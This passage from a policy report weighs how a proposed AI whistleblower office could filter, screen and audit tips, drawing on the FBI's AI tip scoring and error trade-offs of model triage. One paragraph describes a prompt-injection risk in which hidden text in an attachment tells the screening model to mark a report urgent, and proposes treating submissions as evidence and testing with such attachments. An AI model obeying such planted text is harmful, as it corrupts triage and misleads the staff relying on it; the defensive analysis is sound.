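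| Design choice | What it blocks | Whom it may deter or exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders only | Nearly all users' reports | Researchers with repeatable tests; outsiders like Markopolos |
| Named senders only | Casual and automated reports | Insiders who fear for their careers |
| Anonymity only through a lawyer | Anonymous reports that no lawyer will back | Contractors who can't find or pay a lawyer |
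| Sworn statement | Some liars | Honest people unsure of details |
| Penalty for lying | Liars who take it seriously | Insiders who fear that the company will accuse them of lying |
| Filing fee | Idle and mass filing | Low-paid insiders |
| Separate queue for insiders | Nothing, but it delays other reports | Outsiders, if their queue never moves |
| Minimum sanction before payment | Reward claims for small breaches | People who know of grave dangers that carry small fines |
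| No duty to answer every report | Long correspondence and appeals | People who already doubt that anyone will act |

Closing the office to outsiders would remove most of the volume, but it would also exclude the researcher, whose claim a reviewer can test without anyone's cooperation. Accepting tips from everyone but reading insiders' tips first would keep most of the benefit of closing it. The office could also limit rewards to insiders and to outsiders who submit a test that others can repeat. Users could still report without payment, though some who hoped for money would stop.

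An AI whistleblower office should make anonymous reporting easier than the SEC does. Specialists told GAO that legal fees may put employees off reporting, and a contractor on an hourly wage is an obvious example. Beri and Baker suggest letting AI whistleblowers file through either a lawyer or an anonymous online platform. A platform like the EU's would let the office contact anonymous senders, but their reports would probably be worse on average because no lawyer would have screened them. The office would need to learn a whistleblower's identity to pay an award, but it could wait until an award is due.

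A sworn statement costs almost nothing and makes sense as a condition for payment, but it would not stop the user, who believes every word. Requiring it from everyone could discourage a contractor who saw 14 bad results but isn't certain whether the total was 200 or 210. The form could ask people to mark what they saw themselves, what they heard from others and what they infer, so that an honest mistake in an inference doesn't look like a lie. Criminal penalties should apply only to deliberate falsehoods. Beri and Baker also propose an advice service to help people judge whether they have reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. The service would take staff time, but it could improve some weak reports and keep others from being filed.

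A filing fee looks harder to justify, because people who are wrongly sure of their tips would still pay it. An office could instead charge only people who have already filed several failed reports, and refund the fee for any later report that succeeds.

Requiring a minimum sanction before paying a reward works badly where fines are as low as SB 53's. The office could instead pay a fixed sum when a report leads it to confirm a severe danger, even if no fine follows.

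Writing every sender a personal letter would take 10,000 hours (20,000 letters at half an hour each), more than the five employees work in a year. But not replying could discourage people from reporting. In Beri and Baker's 30 cases, at least 40 percent of the whistleblowers were discouraged by doubt that anyone would act. All of them reported anyway, but the sample leaves out people who had the same doubt and stayed silent. The office could send personal letters only to people whose reports reach technical review, and give everyone else a standard reason for its decision. The personal letters would then take about 900 hours. The law should let the office close a report without giving the sender a right to appeal in court.

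### Software that sorts tips

A language model could provide the better first screen, and the FBI has used software for a similar job since 2019. The FBI's tip line receives about 4,300 calls and electronic tips a day, according to The Washington Times (2024). Reviewing each one for 20 minutes would take about 290 employees.

According to the Department of Justice's 2023 inventory of AI tools, the system scores each tip by the probability that it has "lead value", for example because it contains a threat to life or deserves referral to another agency. The tips with the highest scores go to the front of the queue. FBI officials say a person still assesses every tip, according to FedScoop's *The FBI is using AI to mine threat tips*. But staff review social media posts directed to the FBI only if they score above a set threshold.

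By May 2026 the bureau was also using AI to transcribe calls, summarise them and compare them with other complaints, according to the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI*. Patel, the FBI's director, credits the process with stopping a mass shooting at a school in North Carolina. A success like that shows the tools can be useful, but not how often they give a serious tip a low score.

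The FBI doesn't appear to have published an error rate. FedScoop obtained internal documents, but the section on scores was blacked out. In a 2019 email, an FBI technology specialist discussed two tips that "would have been closed in the new workflow" and warned colleagues not to expect the algorithm to catch everything. The email concerned a very small sample, and the software has probably improved since.

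The training data is a more lasting concern. The model learned from past decisions by the people who review tips, including their mistakes. Staff closed the Parkland call, and unless somebody corrected the record, a model trained on it would learn that such calls have little value. An AI whistleblower office would have no past decisions to train a model on, and a model trained on another agency's decisions would learn to recognise good reports about other kinds of wrongdoing.

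Official inventories do little to help outsiders judge these tools. In January 2026 the Justice Department listed 50 FBI uses of AI, and none of those it classed as high-impact had completed the required risk-management steps, according to FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* (2026). FedScoop does not specify whether tip scoring is one of them. FedScoop (2026) reported that the FBI had 139 approved uses by August. According to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, federal agencies reported completed pre-deployment testing for only 45 of 445 high-impact systems. They gave no answer for another 318, some of which may have been tested.

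How the office uses a model matters as much as how accurate the model is. Suppose a model discards 80 percent of the baseless reports and 5 percent of the serious ones before anyone reads them. Staff then read about 4,000 of the 20,000 reports. The remaining baseless reports will be the more plausible ones, so suppose readers pass 30 percent of them instead of 9 percent. The total work falls from about 21,200 hours to 11,100, but the office misses roughly one more serious report.

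A safer use is to let people read everything and have the model check what they reject. An FBI official described this arrangement in 2024, with language models reviewing tips after a person had read them. If the model sent the 200 most promising rejected reports back to a reader, the second reading would take only 67 hours. This check can recover serious reports that readers wrongly rejected, without affecting the ones they passed. But people still have to read every report, so an overwhelmed office might still need the model to decide which ones they read first.

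Senders will adapt to any automatic screening. The Bloomberg Government commentary *SEC’s Motives for AI Adoption Could Strengthen Market Oversight* proposes using generative AI to sort the SEC's tips by how specific and verifiable they are. A chatbot can add specific dates and job titles to a baseless accusation in seconds, while a frightened insider may leave them out to avoid being recognised. Verifiable details are harder to fake, but someone has to check them. A sender could also hide text in an attachment telling the model to mark the report urgent. The office should treat everything in a submission as evidence, never as instructions, and test the system with such attachments before opening.

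The best models come from the companies this office would investigate. If the office sent the contractor's report to a model running on the accused company's servers, the company might be able to read the accusation. The office should run a model on its own computers, even if that model is weaker. It should also remove names before giving the model the text, though that may not be enough to hide the contractor's identity when only three people ran the test. The IRS keeps information about whistleblowers in a separate file, according to GAO, and the office could do the same.

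### Auditing rejected tips

Agencies often learn about a missed report only after a disaster. DOJ OIG, the Justice Department's internal watchdog, counted more than 20 attacks by homegrown extremists in the United States since September 2001. The FBI had closed an investigation or assessment of some of the attackers before they struck, and it reviewed what had happened afterwards. A falsified safety test might never be discovered this way, because the company can keep hiding it and it may not cause harm for years.

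The office therefore has to look for its own mistakes, but a simple random sample works poorly when serious reports are rare. In the smaller case, 2 of the 1,804 rejected reports are serious. Reviewing a random 100 of the rejected reports takes 800 hours and has about an 11 percent chance of finding either serious one. If the auditors find none, they can't rule out that the rejected pile contains about 50 serious reports.

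Audits would be more informative if auditors sampled most heavily where a mistake is likely or costly, such as reports from insiders, allegations of severe danger, and cases where the model and the reader disagreed. They would still need a smaller random sample of everything else to find kinds of serious reports that nobody had thought to look for.

The office could also plant test reports. Staff outside the intake team would write 100 realistic serious reports and mix them with the real ones over the year. Reading them would take 33 hours, and an auditor would withdraw each one before technical review. If readers pass 90 of them, they probably pass between 83 and 94 percent of all reports of that kind. Some of the test reports should be in poor English, some should lack names or dates, and some should appear to come from outsiders, because these are the sound reports that a hurried reader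 or a model is most likely to reject.
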